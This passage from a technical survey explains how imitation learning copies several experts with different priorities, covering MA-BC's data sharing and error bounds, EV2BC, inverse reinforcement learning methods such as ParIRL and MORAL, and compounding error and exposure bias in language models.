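Li and colleagues use the one-state rule to trace the whole front. They start from a single Pareto-optimal policy and, at each corner, evaluate the policies that differ from the current one in one state. With 1,000 states and two actions, there are 1,000 such policies at each corner, out of $2^{1000}$ deterministic policies. An imitation learner can't do this because it doesn't see the rewards. It can only take advantage of the similarity between these policies by sharing data.

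The theorem applies to neighbours on the front, but real experts may be far apart. Experts A and B, for example, differ in all three states of the fork game. We can still get from A to B along the front by changing the action at R, then at the fork, then at L. Changing the action at the fork first would give a policy that earns only (0.1, 0). The theorem shows that similar Pareto-optimal policies exist, but whether a particular group of experts agrees in most states depends on the experts and the task.

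### The algorithm line by line

MA-BC starts with a separate dataset for each expert and then takes four steps:

1. Find every state that at least two experts visited and in which their recorded actions differ. Mark these states as divergent.
2. Merge all the datasets and remove every recording of a marked state, whichever action it contains. The rest is the common data.
3. For each expert, add the common data to that expert's own dataset and train a clone on the result by ordinary behavioural cloning.
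4. Return all the clones, one for each expert.

MA-BC treats experts as agreeing in a state unless their recordings there conflict, so the common data include states that only one expert visited.

For deterministic experts and a finite set of states, the resulting clone copies its own expert in every state that appears in that expert's recordings. In other states, it uses the action from the common data, or acts at random if the common data lack the state too.

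With two experts, MA-BC fills the gaps in each expert's table with entries from the other's. The experts can contradict each other only in a state they both visited, and there each clone follows its own expert anyway. Marking divergent states therefore changes a clone's choices only when there are three or more experts. For example, if experts 2 and 3 disagree in a state that expert 1 never visited, expert 1's clone has no basis for choosing between them, so it acts at random.

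Borrowing can also introduce mistakes. If ten recordings of expert A all lack R, the clone of A borrows expert B's action there and leaves. It then loses 0.09 on the objective A cares about, while a separate clone that chose at random at R would lose half as much. Both clones are on the Pareto front in this case, but the borrowed action takes the clone further from A's trade-off.

### How much data sharing saves

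Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that the clone of a Pareto-optimal expert $\ell$ is an ε-Pareto policy, judged by its expected return, with a margin of

$$\varepsilon_\ell=C_\ell\,\frac{|\mathcal{S}_{\text{common}}|}{e(1-\gamma)^2N}+\frac{|\mathcal{S}_{\text{divergent}}|}{e(1-\gamma)^2N_\ell}.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of samples from all experts, and $N_\ell$ is the number from expert $\ell$. In a common state, one sample from any expert is enough to learn the right action, so the first term shrinks as the merged dataset grows. In a divergent state, only expert $\ell$'s own samples are reliable, so the proof counts an error whenever they don't include the state, which accounts for any errors from copying another expert's action.

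The factor $C_\ell$ is the concentrability, the largest ratio between how often expert $\ell$ visits a common state and how often the merged data contain it:

$$C_\ell=\max_{s\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{common}}}\frac{\nu^{\pi_\ell}(s)}{\bar\nu(s)},$$

where $\nu^{\pi_\ell}(s)$ is the share of expert $\ell$'s discounted visits that go to $s$ and $\bar\nu(s)$ is the expected share of the merged samples that come from $s$. If all the experts visit every common state equally often, $C_\ell=1$. If two experts supply equal amounts of data and the other expert visits each common state at least half as often as expert $\ell$ does, $C_\ell$ is at most 4/3.

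Suppose 10 of the 1,000 states are divergent, $\gamma=0.9$, the concentrability is 1, and the maximum return is 10. The table gives the bound for an expert's clone.

| The expert's own samples | The other expert's samples | Separate clone | MA-BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 190,000 | 3.7 | 0.22 |
| 190,000 | 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Two experts with equal datasets each gain about a factor of two, because sharing doubles the data on almost every state. An expert with few recordings gains much more, because its 10,000 samples only have to cover the 10 states where it differs from the other expert, instead of all 1,000.

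This gain disappears if the experts rarely visit the same states. Suppose the expert with 10,000 samples visits a common state that the other expert never reaches. The ratio in that state is 200,000/10,000, or 20, and the bound returns to 3.7. $C_\ell$ never exceeds $N/N_\ell$, so the bound for MA-BC is never weaker than the bound for a separate clone.

The formula is pessimistic here because the proof applies the largest ratio to every common state. If we use each state's own ratio in the same calculation, one state with a ratio of 20 and 989 with a ratio of 1 give a first term of about 0.19, compared with 3.6 when all 990 are given a ratio of 20. The average ratio over the common states therefore indicates how much sharing helps better than the maximum does.

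### Why neither term can be avoided

A lower bound shows that no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can remove either term in general, up to constant factors. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues build a task with one block of states common to two experts and a private block for each. The experts choose different actions in the first state. Expert $\ell$ then enters the common block with probability $p_\ell \le 1/2$, and otherwise enters its own private block.

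Each block adapts Rajaraman and colleagues' rare-state task for a single expert. The right action earns a reward and draws a new state from the same block, while the wrong one ends all further reward. The learner has to guess in rare states that are missing from the recordings. Recordings from both experts help in the common block, but only an expert's own recordings help in its private block.

The draw of a new state after every correct action makes errors compound. A clone that makes a mistake with probability $q$ at each step in a block loses

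$$\frac{u\,q}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma q)}$$

compared with the expert, where $u$ is the reward for a right action. With $\gamma=0.9$, $u=1$ and $q=0.001$, the loss is 0.099. If a mistake cost only one step's reward, the loss would be 0.01. When $q$ is small, the formula is close to $uq/(1-\gamma)^2$, which gives the squared horizon in the lower bound. In an earlier construction by the same researchers, a mistake at a rare state could happen only once per run, and the bound lacked one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

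Every right action gives a positive reward on both objectives, so a mistake here lowers the clone's return on both and leaves it below the front. The compounding error of single-expert cloning therefore remains with several experts, even when the data is split correctly. The construction also shows that some dependence on concentrability is unavoidable. It doesn't show whether the maximum ratio is the right measure, because the ratio is the same for every state the experts visit in the common block.

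The lower bound applies to learners that must return a policy tied to each expert. Otherwise, a learner could copy the expert with the most data and return that clone several times. In the table, a separate clone of the expert with 190,000 samples has a bound of 0.19, almost the same as with MA-BC. Sharing therefore helps little here if a user wants any policy near the front, but it matters if they want the trade-off of the expert with only 10,000 samples.

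### Tests in grid worlds

In the three grid worlds where pooled cloning stayed below the front, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues found that MA-BC approached the front with less data than separate clones did. For both methods, they averaged the distance to the front over the two experts' clones.

Distance to the front doesn't fully test whether MA-BC recovers each expert, because a clone can be on the front but at a different point from its expert. In the fork game, a clone of A that takes B's action at R has a distance of zero. Comparing each clone's return with its own expert's would have detected this error.

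Further experiments varied how much the experts' visits overlap. In the lower-bound task, where the concentrability is known exactly, MA-BC's advantage over separate clones grew as concentrability fell. In Deep Sea Treasure and Resource Gathering, the researchers varied the probability that an episode starts in a random cell instead of a fixed one. MA-BC's advantage grew with more random starts, as expected if random starts make the experts visit more of the same cells. But they also increase the number of cells in which each clone has to act well, so greater overlap may not explain the whole effect.

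Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also examined the mistakes that borrowing causes when data are scarce. In Deep Sea Treasure, they trained a clone of the expert who minimises time, using five trajectories from that expert and five from the expert who seeks the most valuable treasure. The clone borrowed many useful actions, but in four places it copied the treasure-seeker and moved away from the nearest treasure. With 50 trajectories from each expert, this bias almost vanished because the time-minimising expert had visited most of these places and its own demonstrations replaced the borrowed ones.

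The correction works only in states that the clone's own expert visits. With enough data, this limitation matters little, because a state the expert rarely visits has little effect on a clone that copies the expert accurately elsewhere. With a small dataset, though, a clone may make a mistake, reach a state its own expert never demonstrated, and then copy another expert with different priorities.

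These results all come from the paper that introduced MA-BC, and each dataset had only two experts. Marking divergent states affects the clone's choices only when there are at least three experts, so these results don't test that effect.

### A quadcopter and the tolerance δ

Two experts almost never visit exactly the same state if states are continuous, so MA-BC needs a different rule for sharing. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues let the clone of expert $\ell$ borrow a pair $(s',a')$ from another expert if expert $\ell$'s own data contain a pair $(s,a)$ with

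$$\|s-s'\|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\|a-a'\|\le L_\ell\|s-s'\|.$$

The tolerance $\delta$ sets how close the two states must be. The number $L_\ell$ is the most that expert $\ell$'s action can change per unit of distance between states. If both experts followed the same policy, every pair within distance $\delta$ would pass the second test.

The continuous rule is more cautious than the discrete one. Discrete MA-BC borrows an action unless there is a contradiction, even in a state the clone's own expert never visited. The continuous rule requires an example of similar behaviour nearby, so it can't fill large regions missing from that expert's data.

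Even a pair that passes both tests may be wrong for expert $\ell$. The borrowed action can differ from $a$ by up to $L_\ell\delta$, and expert $\ell$'s true action at $s'$ can differ from $a$ by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the error is at most $2L_\ell\delta$. A larger tolerance gives the learner more data but allows larger errors.

The test used a simplified quadcopter simulation. The state has 12 numbers, including position, tilt and speed, and the policy sends four commands, one for thrust and three for rotation. One expert reached its target quickly, while the other put less weight on position errors and saved energy. Both experts were linear controllers, and the researchers fitted linear clones to their recordings with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

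For the energy-saving expert, a large tolerance greatly reduced the distance to the front when data were very scarce. With plenty of data, a small tolerance gave the lowest error. The best tolerance also shrank when the dataset grew from 40 to 100. Unlike in the grid worlds, more data alone don't correct the bias at a fixed tolerance, since exact contradictions almost never occur.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues call the continuous version a heuristic and give no guarantee for it. They also calculated $L_\ell$ from the experts' true controllers, which a learner with only recordings wouldn't have. The sharing rule also includes no check that the clone keeps the system stable. A quadcopter that tilts and receives no correction keeps accelerating sideways, so it is not open-loop stable. The earlier results on continuous actions show how serious copying errors can be in such systems.

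### Imperfect and inconsistent experts

The bound assumes Pareto-optimal experts only to show that the clones are near the front. MA-BC can still copy a careless expert accurately, but the copy will be about as far below the front as the expert is. Carelessness also creates more divergent states, which leaves less data to share.

Some methods try to estimate which demonstrators are careless. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) estimates each demonstrator's level of expertise without labels for expertise or sample quality. It tests this on Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, with two to eight demonstrators who each supply 5,000 samples. A single level of expertise makes sense if everyone has the same goal, but ranking a fast driver against a safe one requires first deciding how to weigh speed against safety.

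The bound also assumes that each expert always takes the same action in the same state. If a Pareto-optimal expert randomises and its recordings are labelled, a clone that takes the expert's actions in the wrong proportions only moves along the front, as with the coin-tossing expert. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues sketch how a bound for experts that randomise might work but don't prove one.

Randomness in the experts' actions can still stop MA-BC from sharing data. Suppose two experts each visit a common state 100 times, and 1 per cent of all actions are slips. The chance of at least one slip among the 200 recordings is 87 per cent, and one is normally enough for MA-BC to mark the state as divergent. MA-BC then can't use the usual action for a third expert who never visited the state, even though the first two choose it 99 per cent of the time. With more recordings, MA-BC will eventually mark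 almost every state that several experts visit often as divergent. Ignoring rare disagreements would be an obvious remedy, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

The bound also counts independent samples, whereas successive states in a recorded trajectory depend on each other. In a task where each episode stays in one state, 100 recorded steps from an episode show no more than a single sample would. If the steps of an episode are as informative as independent samples, each episode contributes about $1/(1-\gamma)$ samples. The bound, measured in episodes, then grows linearly with the horizon instead of quadratically. This matches the rate Foster and colleagues found for one deterministic expert with dense rewards and shared parameters.

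### Recordings without names

MA-BC needs to know which expert made each recording. If the data are unlabelled, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues first sort the divergent actions by expert with the graph that links actions from the same trajectory, which they call a consistency graph. The chance that a necessary link is missing adds a third term to the bound,

$$\frac{m_\ell\,(K-1)(1-p)^N}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

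where $m_\ell$ is the share of expert $\ell$'s visits that go to divergent states. As before, $K$ is the number of divergent states and $p$ the lowest probability that a sample contains a necessary link. With $K=10$, $p=0.01$, $\gamma=0.9$ and half the visits in divergent states, this term is about 3 for 500 samples and 0.02 for 1,000. It soon becomes negligible if the graph never joins two experts.

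The graph can merge experts who act differently. Suppose three drivers reach a junction, where the first turns left, the second turns right and the third goes straight on. At a later crossing, the first two wait and the third goes ahead. The graph has a single point for waiting at the crossing, so it links turning left with turning right and treats the first two drivers as one expert. Their shared clone then sometimes turns left and sometimes right at the junction, as in pooled cloning.

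A slip can have the same effect even with only two experts. If expert A once takes B's action in a divergent state and acts normally in another, that trajectory joins the two experts' pieces of the graph. If this happens in one recording out of 1,000, the chance that the graph has merged the experts is 39 per cent after 500 recordings and 63 per cent after 1,000. More data therefore makes the graph more likely to contain all the correct links, but also more likely to contain a false one. The guarantee assumes there are no false links.

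### Keeping or dropping whole experts

A simpler way to divide the data is to select some experts and discard the rest. Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues do this in *Select to Perfect* (2024) for recordings of groups, such as cars in traffic or players in a team game. Each recording has one score for the whole group, such as the number of accidents. They estimate each member's Exchange Value, the expected change in the score when that member replaces another randomly chosen member. Their method, EV2BC, then clones only the members whose Exchange Value exceeds a threshold.

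This works well if some of the demonstrators are simply bad. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested it in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked with 100 simulated players, a quarter of whom tried to hinder the team. In one of the two kitchens, cloning everyone scored 40.8, cloning only the members of successful groups scored 64.8, and EV2BC scored 104.2. In the other kitchen, EV2BC scored 12.4 and selection by group 14.6, a difference within the variation between runs. With recordings of anonymous human players in the first kitchen, the gain was smaller: cloning everyone scored 153 and EV2BC scored 171.

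EV2BC needs a score, which MA-BC doesn't, and it treats all of a demonstrator's recordings alike. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues point out that with two experts, EV2BC must either keep both and average them or keep one and lose the other's data. In the fork game, adding the two rewards gives A and B the same score, so any threshold keeps both or neither. If it keeps both, the clone is the dominated average. Giving the first reward more weight would keep A's recordings and discard B's, including any that would help A's clone in states where the experts agree.

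The two approaches could complement each other, with a score used to remove players who sabotage the team before MA-BC shares the remaining recordings. The threshold would have to be lenient, because a single score also gives a low rank to a Pareto-optimal expert whose priorities differ from those the score reflects.

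## Trade-offs that no expert demonstrated

MA-BC returns one policy for each expert, so its user can only pick a trade-off that one of the experts already chose. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues define the learning problem to allow more policies than experts, but MA-BC doesn't produce any extra ones. Alternating between the clones is episode mixing, which falls below the front unless the experts share an optimal face. In the one-state task with the compromise action that neither expert takes, the shortfall was a third of the maximum return.

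Finding the front between the experts is harder than copying them, because it requires information about the rewards.

### Which recombination is right?

Neither A nor B demonstrates the other two corners of the fork game's front, (0.82, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.82), but both corners can be reached using only the experts' actions. The first policy takes A's action at the fork and at L, and B's action at R. The second policy mirrors the first. Because A and B act differently in all three states, choosing one expert's action in each state can produce any of the game's eight deterministic policies, including the four dominated ones.

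A learner with only the recordings can't tell the good recombinations from the bad ones. Suppose leaving at L gives $(1, x)$ and leaving at R gives $(x, 1)$, with $x=0$ in the original game. Whenever $x$ is below 0.9, expert A prefers going back from R and expert B prefers going back from L, so the recordings are the same for all these values of $x$. The table compares two possible values of $x$.

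| Fork, L, R | Whose actions | Return if $x=0$ | Return if $x=-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, leave, leave | A, A, B | (0.82, 0.1), on the front | (0.62, −1.54), dominated |
| right, leave, leave | B, A, B | (0.1, 0.82), on the front | (−1.54, 0.62), dominated |
| right, leave, go back | B, A, A | (0.1, 0), dominated | (0.1, −0.2), on the front |
| left, go back, leave | A, B, B | (0, 0.1), dominated | (−0.2, 0.1), on the front |
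| either, go back, go back | either, B, A | (0, 0), dominated | (0, 0), on the front |

When $x=-2$, the result reverses for every recombination. Each exit now lowers one objective by more than it raises the other, so someone who weighs them equally should never leave. Following A in three episodes out of four and never leaving in the fourth earns about (0.68, −1.37), which dominates the first row.

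The learner can do without the rewards in one case, when two experts are neighbours on the front and every state can be a start state. Every recombination of their actions is then Pareto-optimal, by the argument behind the Pareto path theorem. But whether two experts are neighbours also depends on the rewards.

### Inferring a reward from each expert

Multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning is meant to produce trade-offs that no expert demonstrated. The learner infers a reward function from each expert's recordings, takes a weighted sum of these functions, and trains a policy in the environment to maximise that sum. Changing the weights and retraining produces other trade-offs.

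Averaging rewards is different from averaging behaviour. In the one-state task, the equally weighted rewards of the three actions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.83, so a learner that maximises the weighted sum takes the third action, the compromise.

For this to reach the front, each inferred reward has to rank policies as the expert's true objective does, including policies that neither expert would follow. It doesn't have to equal the true reward, since multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged. Potential shaping also preserves the ranking. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which has the same average for every policy because it depends only on the start state $s_0$.

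Shaping remains harmless when the learner adds several rewards together, but the scale of each reward matters more. If the learner infers twice the true reward for the first objective, a weight of $w$ on it acts like a weight of $2w/(1+w)$. In the original fork game, the two middle corners are best for weights between 0.474 and 0.526. With the doubled reward, this range moves to between 0.310 and 0.357. The front hasn't changed, but a user who asks for an even balance now gets expert A, an extreme. A learner that tries weights in steps of 0.1 would jump from B at 0.3 to A at 0.4 and miss both middle corners.

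A reward function is identifiable if the recordings determine it up to changes that don't affect the ranking. In the fork game, $x$ is not identifiable. Perfect experts are particularly uninformative because their choices don't show how bad the alternatives are. Suppose the first expert in the one-state task instead chose each action with probability proportional to $e^{10r}$, where $r$ is the action's reward. It would take the third action 16 per cent of the time and the second almost never, which reveals that the third is nearly as good as the first. But the learner also has to know the factor of 10. If it assumes the same factor for every expert, it will infer larger rewards for a more consistent expert and give that expert more influence over the sum.

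Recordings from one expert can also help infer another's rewards if the experts share the same objectives but weight them differently. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Diverse Experts*, use this idea in MOIQ, which infers a reward vector for each expert and penalises differences between the vectors, an approach they call reward consensus. A second network predicts the preferences behind unlabelled recordings. They report that MOIQ approaches expert-level performance when every recording has a preference label, and is competitive when labels are few or noisy.

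To see why consensus can help, suppose a third expert in the fork game puts a weight of 0.51 on the first objective, turns left, and leaves at both L and R. If the learner knows this weight and the form of the rewards, it can compare leaving at R, worth $0.51x+0.49$, with going back, worth $0.9(0.51+0.49x)$. Since the expert leaves at R, $x$ must be at least −0.45. This rules out the game with $x=-2$ and implies that turning right and leaving at both exits is Pareto-optimal, although nobody demonstrated it.

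With correct rewards, weighted sums can find every corner of the front. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for a learner that receives comparisons between pieces of behaviour instead of demonstrations. Under its assumptions, the policies learned for all the weights make up the entire convex front, in the limit of long pieces. However, someone has to supply comparisons for different weights, including weights that may not match their own preferences.

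### ParIRL: working inwards from two experts

Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024), in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*, start from two datasets, each from an expert with a different priority. Their method, ParIRL, can act in the environment but never sees the true rewards. It builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL whose discriminator has the form

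$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{\tilde r(s,a,s')}}{e^{\tilde r(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Here $D$ estimates the probability that a step came from the expert, and $\tilde r$ is the inferred reward. ParIRL then proceeds in rounds:

1. Run AIRL separately on each expert's data to get two reward functions and two policies.
2. Run both policies and record what they do.
3. Starting from each of the two rewards, train a new one on the merged recordings, with a penalty that keeps it at chosen distances from both old rewards. Train a policy for each new reward at the same time.
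4. Repeat from step 2 with the new pair, keeping all the policies found so far.

Step 3 uses two chosen distances from the new reward to the two old ones. One is small, so that each new policy is close to the one it came from, and together they add up to the distance between the old rewards. Distance is measured with EPIC, which removes the effect of shaping and then takes $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards being compared over sampled transitions, so differences of scale are ignored. No new reward can meet both targets exactly, because EPIC behaves like straight-line distance between points on a sphere. The best fits are weighted sums of the two old rewards, up to scale and shaping.

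The evidence for ParIRL comes from its experiments. Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss of the resulting policy, but the proof starts by replacing the true rewards with the inferred ones, which assumes that the inference succeeded. The bound is also very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and equal weights on two uncorrelated rewards, it is more than 2,200 times the typical reward per step, while the whole discounted return is only about 100 times that reward.

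The experiments used a simple car and several simulated bodies, with speed and energy use as the objectives in most tasks. The main measure was hypervolume, the area, counted from a fixed reference point, of return vectors that at least one learned policy equals or beats on both objectives. In the fork game, measured from (0, 0), A and B alone have a hypervolume of zero, and adding the two middle corners raises it to 0.154. The other imitation methods trained on mixtures of the two datasets in different proportions. The last column adds a distillation step, which trains one network to reproduce all of ParIRL's policies.

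| Task | Learner given the true rewards | Diffusion cloning | GAIL | AIRL | ParIRL | ParIRL, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6.06 | 3.95 | 4.95 | 5.01 | 5.37 | 5.89 |
| Swimmer | 5.60 | 3.56 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 4.56 | 4.96 |
| Cheetah | 5.09 | 3.97 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.97 | 5.27 |
| Ant, speed and energy | 6.30 | 3.73 | 3.63 | 4.08 | 4.71 | 4.99 |
| Ant, two directions | 6.78 | 3.76 | 4.18 | 4.49 | 5.37 | 5.61 |

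ParIRL beat the other imitation methods in every row, as one would expect if merged data pull a learner towards the mean of the experts. It also needed 13 to 25 per cent as many training steps as the inverse reinforcement learning baselines, because each round starts from the previous one. It scored slightly below a learner with the true rewards for the car, but about 20 per cent below for the first Ant task, even after distillation. On Cheetah, the distilled policy scored higher than the learner with the true rewards, so that learner isn't a strict upper limit.

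These results warrant caution, partly because each comes from only three random seeds. Kim and colleagues also excluded policies whose returns were out of order for their preferences before computing the hypervolume. Excluding policies can only lower the score, and it probably hurt the baselines more, since their policies were more often out of order. In a car task with three objectives, ParIRL scored 1.87 without distillation and AIRL scored 1.88, so ParIRL's whole advantage came from distillation, which raised its score to 2.79.

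In one ablation, replacing EPIC with mean squared error as the distance between rewards lowered hypervolume from 4.97 to 3.37 on Cheetah and from 5.37 to 2.28 on the second Ant task. Mean squared error treats a rescaled or reshaped copy of a reward as a different reward, even though the copy and the original lead to the same behaviour.

In a driving simulator, Kim and colleagues applied ParIRL to recordings of a slow driver who stayed in lane and a fast one who often overtook. ParIRL produced policies between the two styles, and those closer to the fast style changed lanes more often. This example is only an illustration and doesn't measure how close the policies are to the Pareto front.

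### MORAL: letting a person choose the weights

ParIRL produces a range of policies and leaves the choice to the user. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, search for a single policy that suits one person. They run AIRL on each expert's labelled recordings and then learn the weights by asking the person to compare pairs of runs. If $r(\tau)$ is the vector of inferred rewards for run $\tau$, MORAL assumes that the person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

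$$\frac{e^{w\cdot r(\tau_1)}}{e^{w\cdot r(\tau_1)}+e^{w\cdot r(\tau_2)}}.$$

After each answer, it updates a probability distribution over the weights $w$ and continues training on the average weights. It picks questions whose answers should rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible.

The comparisons make the problem of scale less serious because the person judges behaviour rather than giving numbers. An inferred reward with very large values could still make one answer rule out too many weights, so Peschl and colleagues divide each reward by the total that the policy imitating that expert earns on it.

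MORAL was tested in two grid worlds, with simulated answers to its comparison questions. In the first, the agent had to rescue up to six people and spend the rest of its time at a fire extinguisher. The reward for the extinguisher was written by hand, and AIRL inferred the reward for rescuing from 50 demonstrations. After 25 comparisons, MORAL rescued 5.76 people on average and spent 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. A method that learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons, without demonstrations or the handwritten reward, rescued 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps there. The paper also compares MORAL's policies with a Pareto front, but that front was computed from the same inferred reward, so an error in the reward would shift both.

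In the second grid world, one expert helped people and the other cleaned tiles, and both avoided breaking vases. A handwritten reward for delivering packages had no term for vases. MORAL was given a wide range of priorities among delivering, helping and cleaning, and it found mostly non-dominated policies that closely matched them.

The vases also provided a test of what the experts had in common. When Peschl and colleagues used only the two inferred rewards and answered every comparison in favour of the run that broke more vases, the number of broken vases still fell during training. Both rewards penalised breaking vases, and MORAL's weights can't be negative, so no weighting could reward breaking them. This protection disappears if one of the rewards doesn't depend on vases. Policies with more weight on deliveries did break more vases.

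The simulated answers were also less noisy than a person's would be. Replacing a tenth of them with random ones sharply increased the mismatch between the requested priorities and the result.

### Where errors come back

In ParIRL and MORAL, the policy learns in the states its own actions lead to, so small copying errors don't have to compound as they do in cloning. Errors in the inferred rewards are now the main concern. If each inferred reward is within $\eta$ of the true one in every state, for every action, it misjudges any policy's return by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. A policy that is best for the inferred sum therefore loses at most

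$$\frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

on the true sum, if the weights add up to 1, and it is an ε-Pareto policy with this margin. For $\eta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the margin is 2 out of 100. The loss grows only linearly with the horizon, but "in every state, for every action" is a demanding condition. Optimisation tends to find the places where the inferred reward is too high.

Peschl and colleagues found that performance dropped when they trained new policies on rewards that AIRL had already inferred. They took this as a sign that the rewards depended on the states the original policy had visited. A reward that works only near the expert's usual states is least reliable for trade-offs that nobody demonstrated.

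An error in one reward also affects many trade-offs at once. Suppose the true $x$ in the fork game is 0 and the learner infers −2. It still recovers A and B at the extremes, but for equal weights it never leaves and earns (0, 0). Nothing in the recordings would reveal the mistake. A user whose priorities are close to those of one expert may be better off with a clone of that expert, which doesn't depend on inferred rewards.

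ParIRL also risks carrying early mistakes into later rounds, because each round learns from the policies of the round before. The policies in the middle of the front are the furthest from any real expert. Kim and colleagues ran 6 or 11 rounds in these tasks. Hypervolume rose over the rounds, but it can rise even if the middle policies are some way below the front.

The final distillation step is behavioural cloning again. Kim and colleagues list ParIRL's policies in order, assign them evenly spaced preference values, and train a diffusion policy on recordings of all of them. The result is a preference-conditioned policy, which takes the user's preference as an input along with the state. (A preference of 0.3 refers to a position in the list, so it doesn't mean a weight of 0.3 on the first objective.)

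Compounding error could lower the returns of such a policy, but the measured hypervolume shows no clear sign of it. Distilling by plain cloning changed hypervolume from 4.56 to 4.52 on Swimmer and from 5.37 to 5.48 on the second Ant task, and the diffusion policy reached 4.96 and 5.61. However, hypervolume also rewards a set for having many different policies, and a distilled network can produce as many as the user asks for, so the total can rise while individual policies get worse. If compounding did turn out to be a problem, DAgger-style training would be an easy remedy, because the teachers are programs and can be queried at any state the learner reaches.

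A preference-conditioned policy also has to handle preferences that fall between those of its teachers. If a network trained only on A and B responded to a preference halfway between them by averaging their action probabilities, it would reproduce the equal average, whose return is dominated. If it learned from all four corners of the fork's front, each neighbouring pair would differ in only one state, and averaging the two would keep it on the edge between them. ParIRL's 12 to 22 closely spaced teachers should make interpolation safer for the same reason, though nobody has proved this for continuous actions.

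## Language models trained on demonstrations from many people

A language model is a policy that imitates the writing of very many people. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each action adds its token to the text, so the state and action fully determine the next state. The horizon is the length of the answer, which can exceed 10,000 tokens.

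Developers first fit a language model to a large collection of human writing (pretraining) and then to a smaller set of example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Both stages normally minimise the logarithmic loss on the next token, which makes them behavioural cloning on merged data. The guarantees for that loss apply here if the network can represent the whole mixture of writers.

### One writer or a blend

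In the fork game, a memoryless policy can visit every state-action pair as often as experts A and B do on average, and still follow both of them within one episode. An exact clone of text can't do this because the text grows with every token, so no state occurs twice in an answer and every complete answer ends in its own state. A model that reproduces the frequency of each stretch of text in the merged data therefore also reproduces the frequency of each complete answer, which makes occupancy averaging equivalent to episode mixing for text.

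The model does this by inferring the writer from the text so far, as a policy with memory does in the fork game. Suppose half the annotators are direct and half are cautious. When asked about a medicine, direct annotators open with the dose 90 per cent of the time and cautious ones 10 per cent of the time. If an answer opens with the dose, the probability that its writer is direct rises from 50 to 90 per cent. If a second choice is equally strong evidence of a direct writer, the probability rises to about 99 per cent, and from then on the model continues almost exactly as a direct annotator would.

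As in the fork game, committing to one writer doesn't change the average return. A user who asks a bare question also gets a direct or a cautious answer at random, in the same proportions as in the data.

Blending returns when the model infers the writer badly. Suppose an answer involves five choices between two styles, and each annotator always uses the same style. An exact clone picks a style at the first choice and keeps it. A model with too little capacity might give the consistent option a probability of only 0.9 at each of the other four choices, and 34 per cent of its answers would then mix the two styles. Ambiguous prompts make this more likely. A request for a cautious pharmacist's advice identifies the writer before the first token. With a bare question, the only evidence is the model's own opening words, and a polite opening that everyone uses provides none.

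All of this follows from the theory of cloning, and real models may match it only roughly. The same reasoning suggests one way mistakes can compound. An answer with an arithmetic error looks like the work of a careless writer, so an accurate clone of the data should continue it carelessly.

### Exposure bias

A language model is trained to continue text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text. The resulting problem, which researchers call exposure bias, is the same as the compounding error of cloning. According to *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026), a 2019 analysis questioned how large the effect is in open-ended writing, a 2020 analysis linked it to hallucination in machine translation, and a 2022 analysis recast it as compounding error in imitation learning.

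In a well-known 2023 argument, LeCun treated every token as a chance to fail. If each token is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, an answer of $n$ tokens is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. For $e=0.001$, this probability is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 0.7 per cent for 5,000.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that errors in a transformer's output aren't independent, and cites evidence that error rates can fall at some points in a text. It also cites a finding that only about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If only errors in those tokens could make an answer fail, the 5,000-token answer would succeed 64 per cent of the time at the same error rate.

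The argument also assumes that mistakes can't be repaired, as in the task where the first mistake ends all reward. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly makes a similar assumption in its theory of long outputs, namely that later tokens never bring a text closer to the correct one. A model that redoes a calculation after getting an impossible result breaks this assumption, so the theory is too pessimistic for such a model.

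Measurements usually compare a student model with the teacher model it learned from, because the teacher supplies an exact probability for every token. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a measure called excess accumulated error:

$$\mathrm{ExAccErr}(l)=100\%\times\frac{R(l)-l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)}.$$

Here $R(l)$ is the student's total divergence from the teacher over $l$ tokens when the student continues its own text, and $\epsilon(l)$ is its average divergence per token when it continues the teacher's text. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the expected total after 100 tokens is 10, so an actual total of 15 is an excess of 50 per cent. Errors compound if this percentage keeps rising with length. If it stays constant, the student does worse on its own text than on the teacher's, but no worse at the end than at the beginning.

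*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured how far a student model that handles both images and text diverged from its teacher on 1,000 held-out training examples with responses longer than 100 tokens. It summed the divergence along the reference responses and, separately, along the student's own responses. The gap between the two totals widened with length, which confirms exposure bias. But the gap would also widen if the excess per token were constant, so this is weak evidence of compounding. *MemDLM* (2026) reports a ratio instead of a total, and the ratio rose steeply during generation. However, its models were diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right.

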